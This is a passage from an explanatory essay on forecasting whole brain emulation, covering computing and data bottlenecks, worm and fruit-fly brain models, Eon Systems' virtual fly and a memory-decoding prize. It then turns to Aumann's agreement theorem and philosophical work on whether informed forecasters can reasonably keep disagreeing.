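| Level of detail, R | Random, from a bell curve centred on electrophysiology, with a spread of one level |
| Computing power required, C | Calculated from R, using the number of parts at that level and the work each part takes |
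| Budget for the computer, B | Random, from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar in year t, M(t) | An S-shaped curve, fitted to a random resample of past data |
| Start of serious research, S | Random, with every date in the next 30 years equally likely |
| Years needed to develop scanning, a | Random, from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 (negative values become positive) |
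| Years needed to interpret the scans, b | Random, from a broader curve with a standard deviation of 30 |

The three dates are then

T(hardware) = the first year t in which M(t) × B ≥ C,

T(scanning) = S + a, and

T(neuroscience) = S + b.

The budget alone can move the hardware date by decades. A billion dollars buys a thousand times as much computing as a million, which is about ten doublings. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a project with a billion dollars could afford its computer about 20 years before one with a million. The forecast of computing power is far more uncertain than the budget. For the year 2100, the middle 90% of Sandberg's curves range from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar.

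In the main run, hardware was the last of the three to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The run with older data on computing costs had a similar conditional median but many more failures. In that run, the usual bottleneck seemed to change to neuroscience, which was last in 51% of scenarios, compared with 32% for hardware.

Most of that change is an artifact of how the shares were calculated. They evidently exclude scenarios in which emulation never arrives, because inadequate hardware rules out emulation in 51% of the second run's scenarios, more than the 32% listed under hardware. The table includes the scenarios without emulation.

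| Outcome | Main run | Older cost data |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrives, because hardware falls short | 20% | 51% |
| Arrives, with hardware last | 45% | 16% |
| Arrives, with scanning last | 6% | 8% |
| Arrives, with neuroscience last | 28% | 25% |

Hardware delays or prevents emulation in about 65% of scenarios in the main run and 67% in the other. The choice of data hardly affects how often hardware is a limit, but it greatly affects whether a project that lacks computing power can get enough by waiting.

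In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected to the S-shaped curve, which assumes that computing will soon stop getting cheaper. In the version he read, costs approached their floor by about 2040. Sandberg later added the run in which growth never levels off, which has a median of 2115.

Sandberg had even less evidence about neuroscience. He thought nobody could estimate how long an open-ended problem would take before learning what kind of problem it was, and that by then a comparison with similar projects would come "too late to be useful". In his model, serious research starts by 2044 at the latest. The median neuroscientist's date for a human emulation is 2125, 81 years later, so a forecaster who attributes such a late date to neuroscience must expect either a very long wait after research starts or a much later start. Sandberg calls the model "merely a convolution of given prior distributions"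 because its inputs are his own guesses. The model combines them consistently but provides no evidence for them.

The model also has no date for recording a living brain. Anyone who thinks emulation requires complete recordings would need to add a fourth date to the formula. If progress continues at its past rate, that date would be about 2111, roughly 30 years after the model's 75% date of 2080.

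The bottleneck also affects what people would see before the first human emulation. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will probably emulate small animals years before they can afford the computers to emulate a person. If neuroscience is the last, Sandberg expects that a breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades of little apparent progress. A lack of visible progress is therefore weaker evidence against an early date for someone who thinks neuroscience is the bottleneck.

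### How much computing an emulation needs

Sandberg modelled only processing speed and assumed that projects would have enough storage many years before they had fast enough processors. For a brain the size of a mammal's, Zanichelli and colleagues now consider processing speed a smaller problem than the main limits, memory capacity and the speed of the connections between chips. A simulated neuron needs little arithmetic, but each spike has to reach hundreds or thousands of other neurons, many of them on different chips, so the chips spend most of their time moving data.

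*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion neurons fitted to MRI scans. Schons considers it the closest anyone has come to a model of a whole human brain. It ran at Fudan University in China on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI systems, with about six million neurons on each. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about seven times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time therefore applies to the version with the most firing. At that speed, a simulated day would take four months.

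The model was also much simpler than a brain. It used one basic equation for every neuron and omitted the delays between neurons, many kinds of receptor and ion channel, and all learning. According to Asimov Press, it had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain. If running time grows in proportion to the number of synapses, a real-time run with a realistic number would need about 600 to 1,200 times the performance, or nine to ten doublings. That would take about 20 years if performance doubled every two years, and about 40 if slow progress in memory meant that each doubling took four years.

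Memory requirements depend heavily on the neuron model. Schons estimates that a fairly simple neuron needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory, or 86 terabytes to 8.6 petabytes for a human brain. The GPUs at Fudan had about 224 terabytes in total, enough for the low estimate but only about a fortieth of the high one.

Lu and colleagues also compared their network with functional MRI scans of the person it represented, who was a member of the team. The simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93 at rest, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.53 when the person looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. But the team had tuned the model to the resting signals, using a version with only 200 million neurons. Much larger networks produced highly consistent signals with the same settings. If a network of 200 million neurons and one of 86 billion look nearly alike in an MRI scan,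 a good match to the scan is very weak evidence that the individual neurons are right.

Limits on computing power can justify a date a century away only if emulation needs much more detail than a network of simple spiking neurons. Running a larger simulation on a faster machine wouldn't show how much detail is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend finding out in small animals, by collecting every kind of data from the same individuals and testing which biological details a model needs. If simple neurons were enough to emulate a fly, forecasters would have good reason to stop treating computing power as an obstacle. If the model worked only when it tracked proteins, human emulation would probably never be feasible, by Sandberg's calculations.

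### Why nobody has emulated a worm

Scientists have been trying to simulate the worm *C. elegans* for more than 25 years with little success, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. A lack of computing power can't explain this failure. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons since 1986, and a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

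In 2014 a robot controlled by a model of the worm's nervous system led some people online to announce that a worm's brain was the first to be uploaded. Jeff Kaufman disagreed in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. Nobody knew the strength of each connection or the threshold at which each neuron responds, and the robot's builder seemed to have set every connection to +1 or −1. The worm also learns by changing these strengths, and nobody knew the rules for that either.

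Schons and others say that data is what's missing. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it can crawl, because its head swings by nearly twice its own diameter every second. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* adds that the datasets are too small to support a model of the whole worm. They also come from different animals, which makes combining one worm's wiring with another's activity hard.

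Other researchers think the worm shows how little a wiring diagram explains. At a Columbia University debate reported in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said that having the connectome had not "materially enhanced" scientists' understanding of the worm. A 2021 forum post, *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, was more pessimistic and said that emulation in general now seemed "probably hundreds of years" away.

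The failure does little to show whether the necessary data or the necessary understanding is missing. Even a team that understood worms very well would have failed without the data, and a team with excellent data would probably have failed without the understanding. Because either explanation makes the failure almost certain, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

The failure to emulate the worm is better evidence against the simpler view that a wiring diagram is enough on its own. Suppose someone thinks researchers would have had a 70% chance of emulating the worm by now if wiring were enough, and a 5% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio for their failure is 30/95, or about 0.32, which would lower her credence in that view from 50% to 24%. Her credence should fall less if she thinks too few people tried.

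To find out whether worm emulation has failed for lack of data or lack of understanding, researchers would need to record, stimulate and map all the neurons in the same worms, fit a model to most of the animals, and use it to predict how the rest respond. Byrnes argues that copying a brain requires understanding it. His case would be weaker, at least for small brains, if the model succeeded although nobody could say what most of the neurons were for, and stronger if it failed despite complete data. The experiment may be harder in worms than in some larger animals, so continued failure to emulate the worm wouldn't rule out success with a fly.

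### What the fly feeding model predicted

The best evidence that wiring can reveal function comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled about 127,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, using a connectome and software that inferred from the images which chemical each neuron releases. Every neuron followed the same two equations:

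dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ.

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V is its resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The input to the neuron, g, fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds, and the voltage leaks away over about T = 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Each neuron it connects to then receives an input of 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, positive if the synapses excite and negative if they inhibit. The team could freely adjust only the 0.275, since the other values came from earlier experiments and models.

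The researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. It did in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, activity reached MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and recorded whether the fly extended its proboscis.

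| Model's prediction | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| No extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no extension" every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. The model's positive predictions are stronger evidence than its overall accuracy. It predicted extension for 10 of the 14 types that caused it and for only 1 of the 92 that didn't. A positive prediction therefore has a likelihood ratio of (10/14) / (1/92), or about 66, in favour of the type causing extension.

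Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding the screen of 106 types. Some of the successes were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar, as predicted.

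The model missed the effect of a neuron type called Phantom, probably because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron. The model's neurons start out silent, so Phantom had no activity to suppress. The model also misjudged a type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model omits. When they disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced.

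This is a success for people who expect scientists to infer function from structure, but it covers a small part of what a fly does. The team chose feeding and antennal grooming because other scientists had already identified their inputs and outputs. They also warn that their method would poorly model circuits with a lot of background inhibition or slow chemical signalling. A harder test would use the same method on randomly chosen circuits, with the predictions published before anyone did the experiments.

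### What Eon Systems measured and what it added

On 7 March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. A post the next day said the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and a technical explanation followed on 10 March. Shiu, the first author of the feeding model, is now Eon's head of engineering. He also co-wrote the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so the feeding model, Eon's demonstration and the report are not independent sources.

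According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the software repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a few of its output neurons send commands to the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next. Nearly all the components came from earlier academic work. The table separates what scientists had measured in real flies from what modellers chose, trained or left out.

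| Part | Measured in real flies | Chosen, trained or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | The wiring of about 140,000 neurons | The same simple equations for every neuron |
| Taste and touch | Which neurons detect sugar or a touch on the antennae | How strongly each stimulus activates them, set by hand |
| Vision | The wiring of the pathway that detects motion | A separate trained model, which has little influence on what the fly does |
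| Signals from brain to body | The roles of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry these signals | How much each one changes speed or direction, set by hand |
| Walking | The body's shape, and how real flies walk | Controllers trained in advance to imitate a walking fly |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Not applicable | Largely missing |

The company compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. In the video, the brain model determines when the fly walks and which way it turns, while the controllers move the legs. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* therefore describes the connectome as a switch that triggers ready-made routines. The foundation promotes research on brain emulation, so it has no obvious reason to dismiss a success. It argues that in such a simple environment,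 even random signals could produce movement that looks like a fly's behaviour.

The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. The group trained a separate neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in this way.

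The comparison with Eon's fly is inexact. According to The Transmitter, Eon also used deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to join the brain to the body. Eon wrote in its post that the team set those connections by hand and trained only the walking controllers. In either case, realistic walking is about as probable with the wrong brain as with the right one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The eating is better evidence, because activity reached MN9 in the original model only with the real wiring. But that evidence comes from the 2024 paper, so a forecaster who has already counted it shouldn't count it again when she sees the video.

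Eon and its critics agree on much of this. The company says its results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour, and Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy". *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, found no peer-reviewed account of the combined system as of mid-October 2026. It also traced two accuracy figures that often appear in coverage of the fly, 91% to the 2024 paper and 95% to Eon's announcements. Neither figure measures how accurately the virtual fly copies a real one. The 95% may come from the screen of 106 neuron types, since it matches the result there.

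Eon could answer Turaga's objection by running the virtual fly again with shuffled wiring and the same controllers. Any behaviour that persisted would not be evidence about the connectome. The Carboncopies Foundation would also check the model's internal activity, such as whether the neurons that track a fly's heading behave as they do in a real fly.

A newer map could replace some of the parts that Eon added by hand. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. It includes the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that control the legs. Modellers could use those circuits in place of some of the trained controllers, but would still have to work out how motor neurons move the muscles.

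### Why fixed synapses avoid the hardest question

The Fudan network, the fly feeding model and Eon's fly all have essentially fixed synapses, so they can respond to a stimulus but can't form a lasting memory of it. Schons says no existing brain model contains all the components he considers necessary, one of which is the way activity changes the wiring.

Write w for the strengths of all the synapses. A model with fixed synapses needs only the value of w at the time of the scan. A model that learns also needs a rule for how w changes:

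dw/dt = F(w, activity, chemical signals).

A scan may provide a good estimate of a synapse's strength, w, since larger synapses tend to be stronger. It can't provide F, the rule for how activity changes that strength, because scanning captures each synapse at a single moment and destroys it in the process. Researchers have to learn F from other tissue, by measuring the same synapses before and after known activity, and they may need a different rule for each type of synapse.

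Small errors in F could also accumulate. Suppose a model strengthens one type of synapse by 1% too much every hour. After a day those synapses would be 27% too strong (1.01²⁴ ≈ 1.27), and after a week they would be more than five times as strong as they should be. Real brains have ways of keeping their synapses in balance, and an accurate emulation would need those too. A test lasting a few seconds, like those the fly feeding model passed, would not reveal the problem.

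This crux separates forecasters who might otherwise seem to agree. Dalrymple's plan and the LessWrong memo describe emulations that could not form new memories, so an unsolved F would not delay them. It would delay the kind that Schons and the surveyed neuroscientists were asked about or had in mind. A forecaster who expects the first kind in 2060 and thinks the rules of learning will take another 40 years could answer either 2060 or 2100, depending on which kind she means.

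A good test would start with a fly that had learned as little as possible. Researchers would scan its brain and build a model with the learning rules already fixed. They would then expose both the model and living flies to a smell paired with an unpleasant stimulus. If the model avoided the smell a day later about as often as the flies did, and lost the memory at about the same rate, forecasters would have much less reason to add decades to their timelines to account for learning. If modellers had to adjust the rules for every new task, the problem of modelling learning would remain unsolved.

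### The prize for decoding a memory

An emulation of a particular person also has to contain that person's memories. Hayworth runs Aspirational Neuroscience, which offers $100,000 to anyone who can "decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connectivity" (Carboncopies Foundation, *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize*, 2025). The winner would have to use the wiring of a dead animal's brain to work out something the animal had learned.

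The Brain Preservation Foundation's overview of the prize (2019) is more cautious than Hayworth's essay about where memories are stored. The foundation calls the evidence that they are stored in static structures, such as connections and synapse sizes, compelling but "nowhere near sufficient" to prove this, and says scientists have already identified possible exceptions. It suggests a mouse's fear of a particular sound as a suitable memory to decode.

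A panel at a neuroscience conference in 2025 discussed the prize, which was still on offer when the podcast Brain Inspired released the recording. The panellists included connectome experts from Google Research, the Allen Institute and E11 Bio. They discussed how long people take to proofread a connectome, and how hard it is to agree on what counts as a memory, let alone a "nontrivial" one.

A blind test would avoid some of that difficulty. Researchers could train each of five mice to fear one of four tones, map the relevant parts of their brains, and give the maps to a team that didn't know which mouse had learned which tone. A team that guessed would get all five right once in 4⁵, or 1,024, attempts on average.

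Decoding one memory is much easier than emulating a brain, so success would not mean that emulation was close. Failure would also be ambiguous, because the memory might depend on molecules that the map doesn't show but that a brain preserved well enough would still contain. The prize still addresses a question that divides neuroscientists, whose survey answers on decoding clustered near 10% and near 75%.

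Suppose two neuroscientists hold those credences in the broader claim that a map of the synapses captures most long-term memories. They agree that someone would have a 50% chance of winning the prize within ten years if the claim is true, and a 5% chance if it is false, since one simple memory might be readable even if most are not. A win would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise their credences to about 53% and 97%, narrowing the gap between them from 65 percentage points to 44. Ten years without a win would have a likelihood ratio of 50/95 and lower their credences to about 6% and 61%, leaving a gap of about 56 points.

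## Whether good reasoners can knowingly go on disagreeing

Even if someone won the memory prize, the two neuroscientists' estimates would still be far apart. But both are trained scientists who know the literature, so each one's estimate is a sign that the other may have missed something. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain assumptions, two people who know each other's probabilities can't disagree. Philosophers have since asked what two people should do if they have shared all their evidence and still disagree.

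### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who each assign a probability to the same event. He assumed that they had the same prior, so that before learning anything they would have agreed on the probability of every possible state of the world. Each had then updated by Bayes' rule on what she learned. He also assumed that their current probabilities were common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. If all this holds, the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

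The proof takes only a few lines. A person's information sorts the possible states into groups. She knows which group contains the true state, but can't tell the states within a group apart. Let a be Alice's probability for the event and b be Bob's, and let S be the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. S consists of whole groups of Alice's, and her probability is a in every one of them. So for each such group G,

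P(event and G) = a × P(G).

Adding these up over all her groups in S gives P(event and S) = a × P(S). The same reasoning with Bob's groups gives P(event and S) = b × P(S), so a = b.

Alice and Bob can still disagree if they know each other's probabilities but those probabilities aren't common knowledge. Aumann illustrates this with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the event that the true state is 1 or 4. Alice can only tell {1,2} from {3,4}, and Bob can only tell {1,2,3} from {4}. In state 1, Alice's probability for the event is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob can't rule out state 3, in which Alice wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1, so their probabilities aren't common knowledge.

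The proof also needs assumptions that Aumann didn't state in the theorem. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four, including that the two people's shared prior is common knowledge between them and that both update it by Bayes' rule.

### How repeating a number can change someone's mind

People can make their probabilities common knowledge by announcing them, but each announcement may change the listener's probability. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that if two people with a common prior keep announcing their current probabilities, they will agree after a finite number of steps.

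In their example there are nine equally likely states, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that the true state is 3 or 4. Alice can tell only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Bob can tell only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. The true state is 1. Alice knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so her initial estimate is 1/3. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his is 1/2.

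| Step | Announcement | States this rules out for everyone | States left open | Alice's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Alice: 1/3 again | 4, where she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Bob: 1/3 | None | 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

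Bob changes his mind at step 3, although Alice only repeats her earlier answer of 1/3. By then both know that the state is between 1 and 4. If it were 4, Alice would have known from the start that it was 4, 5 or 6, and Bob's announcement would have ruled out 5 and 6. She would have been certain of the event and announced a probability of 1. Because she says 1/3 instead, Bob can rule out state 4, and his probability falls to 1/3.

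Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. So a forecaster's refusal to change her estimate can itself be evidence, provided she has understood the other side's estimate.

Bob moves to 1/3 because he works out what Alice must have seen to keep giving the same answer, not because he is compromising. In a LessWrong review with the same title as the paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, the reviewer stresses this difference and admits how hard such reasoning is for people. The reviewer imagines getting stuck at "So your credence is now 70%, which implies ... umm ... I got nothing".

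One reason people keep disagreeing is that a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every possible bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who has seen one head in one toss says 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads in four. A listener who hears 2/3 can't tell how many tosses the speaker has seen, and may need several more exchanges to find out.

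Two people can also agree before they have shared everything relevant they know. In an example from the LessWrong review, Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and consider whether they rolled the same number. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once, but they would know the answer if they compared dice. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in that almost any small change to the probabilities removes them. If the dice were slightly unfair, each roll would lead to a slightly different probability, and stating that probability exactly would reveal the roll. Forecasters tend to round their credences to figures like 10% or 50%, which hides this kind of information.

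Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found a condition under which two people who nearly agree are also close to the answer they would reach by sharing all their information. The two people's information must have diminishing returns, meaning that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the others. The dice violate this condition because neither roll is useful without the other. Evidence about emulation may sometimes violate it too, since a wiring diagram and a recording are much more useful when they come from the same animal.

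### How long the conversation would take

Real people might fail to agree simply because they don't have time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected to prove something like this. Instead, Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that Alice and Bob will come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²)

messages, if each message is the sender's current probability. To be within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75%, they need at most 1/(0.25 × 0.25²), or 64 messages. To be within 10 points with a probability of 90%, they need at most 1,000. The bound is the same however much each of them knows.

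The proof uses the square of a person's probability, averaged over all the states she might be in. As she learns more, her probability tends to move towards 0 or 1, so this average rises. While there is at least a δ chance that Alice's and Bob's probabilities differ by more than ε, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

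A short conversation could still require an enormous amount of thought. Aaronson also designed a procedure for people with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). For a 90% chance of agreeing within 10 percentage points, that expression equals a billion. He accepts that the procedure isn't practical. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* adds that each person must know exactly how the other's information sorts the possible states, and that one mistake ruins all the later inferences. The post recommends that people tell each other what they know instead, and notes that honest people with a common prior can reasonably disagree until they have finished doing so.

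But even during the exchange, people who satisfied Aumann's assumptions would not respond to each other as real people do. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance by 2050, and Alice tells him she gives them 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, not the 10% or 15% she might expect him to offer out of politeness. That is because he will have his own information plus whatever he can infer from her estimate, and her 90% is already her best guess of what a better-informed person would conclude.

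In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson calls the opposite pattern "foresee to disagree". It is easy to find in debates about emulation. A forecaster who gives a human emulation a 50% chance by 2075 can share that estimate with a neuroscientist who gives it 10%, and be fairly sure that the neuroscientist's next estimate will still be far below 50%.

### Whether most disagreement is dishonest

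Since people foresee disagreement all the time, at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false for them. Aumann suggested that people might have different priors, or that they might share a prior but make systematic errors like those documented by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews the research since then and concludes that most of the assumptions can be relaxed without much effect. Alice and Bob don't need to know each other's exact numbers, as long as both know that hers is at least as high as his. They also don't need to be certain that the other is honest, because a small chance of dishonesty can justify only a small disagreement. They can even have many biases, if each has a rational core that allows for the unreliability of the rest of their mind. But if they have different priors, they can go on disagreeing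 indefinitely.

Cowen and Hanson think most lasting disagreements come from people's prior belief that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. We object to this kind of bias in other people, such as when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or a school administrator favours his own son for an award.

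Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break the standards of rationality that they apply to others. They tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest in this sense. They think most people are deceiving themselves about why they hold their beliefs, not lying about what they believe.

They also estimate how few people can be free of this fault. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the world's two million academics always discussed things honestly, and that each academic had 1,000 long conversations with random colleagues. The expected number of pairs who had stopped disagreeing dishonestly would be

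(1/10,000)² × 1,000 × 2,000,000 / 2 = 10.

Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs, apart from people with a cult-like devotion to someone else. But ten pairs among two million people would be easy to miss, so not knowing of any is only weak evidence that honest people are rarer than one in 10,000.

"Are Disagreements Honest?", by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, leaves room for some lasting disagreements to be honest. Two people might be born with different general attitudes, such as more or less optimism, that have nothing to do with a high opinion of themselves. Some forecasters of whole brain emulation might disagree for this reason.

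### Where different priors come from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) argued that inborn optimism is also a poor justification for disagreement. Suppose Dana and Erik have read the same papers on emulation and discussed them at length. Dana gives a human emulation by 2100 a 60% chance, and Erik gives it 10%. They decide they must have different priors, because Dana was born an optimist and Erik a pessimist. Hanson's argument concerns what each can then believe about how they got those priors.

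In the standard theory, a Bayesian is always certain what everyone's prior is, so she can't wonder how she came by hers. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier stage at which Dana does not yet know which prior she will get. He calls her beliefs at that stage her pre-prior, q. He then proposes a condition called pre-rationality, which requires her actual prior to match what her pre-prior implies once she learns who got which prior. Given the evidence she shares with Erik, this means

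q(emulation, given that Dana is the optimist and Erik the pessimist) = 60%.

The condition must also hold if they had received each other's priors:

q(emulation, given that Dana is the pessimist and Erik the optimist) = 10%.

Dana must therefore believe that emulation is six times as likely if she, rather than Erik, was born the optimist. In effect, she must think that her own temperament is evidence about how neurons work and that Erik's is not. If she thinks that swapping their temperaments would not change the chance of emulation, the two probabilities must be equal, and she cannot justify a prior that differs from Erik's.

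Biology gives her no reason to think her temperament is special. If optimism is partly genetic, children inherit it by chance and are no more likely to inherit it when it is justified. Hanson says much the same about attitudes children pick up from the adults around them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about rationality, objected to pre-rationality with the example of a robot. Its programmer flips a coin to decide whether the robot will start out believing that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Pre-rationality would require the robot to treat that flip as evidence about all other coins, which seems absurd.

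In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with a robot that knows its prior came from a coin flip and keeps it anyway, even if it breaks no law of probability. But he agrees with Dai that Hanson doesn't explain how such a robot should correct itself. Demski adds that real people don't have pre-priors, so it is unclear why a rule about pre-priors should persuade them. Hanson replied that he was proposing one constraint on rational beliefs and that nobody should expect it to include a complete method for becoming rational.

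Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, rejects Hanson's argument at an earlier step. According to Demski, Yudkowsky holds that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere and that nobody's starting beliefs came from a perfectly unbiased process. Learning that a prior came partly from a bias is therefore not enough reason to abandon it. If a person has strong reasons to think she knows better than her critics, their disbelief is only slight evidence that she is wrong.

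This is a good defence for someone who can state her strong reasons. It helps Dana much less, because she has already told Erik all her reasons and has only her optimism left.

Readers of Demski's post also argued about whether people with arbitrary priors should move towards the average. One imagined that everyone rolls a die at birth and takes a tenth of the result as a prior, which gives an average of 0.35. This reader saw no point in replacing one arbitrary number with another. The reply was that using the average removes the random variation between people. In this example it reduces the expected squared error by about 0.029, the variance of the roll divided by 100, whatever the truth is. The improvement is small, and someone with evidence could do much better.

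### What two forecasters should do after sharing their evidence

Philosophers usually discuss the problem without mentioning priors. They ask what a person should do when she disagrees with an epistemic peer, someone who is about as well informed as she is and about as likely to judge the question correctly.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that peers should give each other's conclusions equal weight. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a race and disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right, she could be 70% confident in every later disagreement too. After a hundred disagreements, she would be almost certain that she had been right more often than her friend and was therefore the better judge, without ever learning the result of a race. Elga considers this absurd, so he concludes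 that she should never have been more than 50% confident.

Under his exact rule, a person who discovers a disagreement should set aside her reasoning about the disputed question and consider how likely she would have been to be right in a disagreement of that kind, given the circumstances. Suppose two friends divide a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other calculates $280. The first can stay confident, because she would have said beforehand that an answer she finds absurd is probably wrong.

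David Christensen defends a similar view, which Biro and Lampert summarise in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*. In his version, two friends work out each person's share of a bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Apart from the disagreement itself, neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake. If one friend could cite the disagreement as a reason to trust the other less, the other could do the same. Both should therefore become less confident in their answers and treat the disagreement as a chance to improve their beliefs.

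On this view, if Dana and Erik are peers, neither can favour a number just because it is their own. They should settle on the same probability, somewhere between 10% and 60%. The figure depends on how they combine their numbers, and a simple average would give 35%.

But Dana and Erik may not be peers in Elga's sense. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have already argued about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to get it wrong, so she doesn't have to give Beth's view equal weight. Dana may likewise expect Erik to be wrong about emulation if they have also disagreed about where the brain stores memories, how much a scan can reveal and how soon AI will speed up research.

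This exception could let almost anyone keep their opinions. Dana used her own reasoning to judge that Erik was wrong about the related questions. If she had started by treating him as a peer and taken the questions one at a time, she would have had to give his view equal weight on each, and could never have built a case against him. The exception is more convincing when independent evidence shows who was right. For example, Dana might have predicted that a model built from a fly's wiring would identify the neurons that trigger feeding, while Erik predicted that it wouldn't.

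Thomas Kelly objects that equal weight neglects the evidence the two people started with. On his total evidence view, Dana should consider both the papers she has read and the fact that Erik interpreted them differently. Suppose the papers support a probability of about 15%. Erik has then interpreted them better than Dana, and both should probably end up closer to 15% than to 35%. If the papers support 35%, Kelly's view and equal weight give much the same answer.

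But Dana thinks the papers support 60%. Advice to follow the better interpretation doesn't help her unless she can find out whose interpretation is better, and she can't do that just by comparing her number with Erik's. Kelly is still right that a compromise between two bad readings of the evidence can be a bad reading too. His view is most useful when the evidence is strong enough to check. Dana and Erik could go through the results of the fly feeding experiment together and soon agree on how many predictions were correct, but they have no comparable way to check a probability for 2100.

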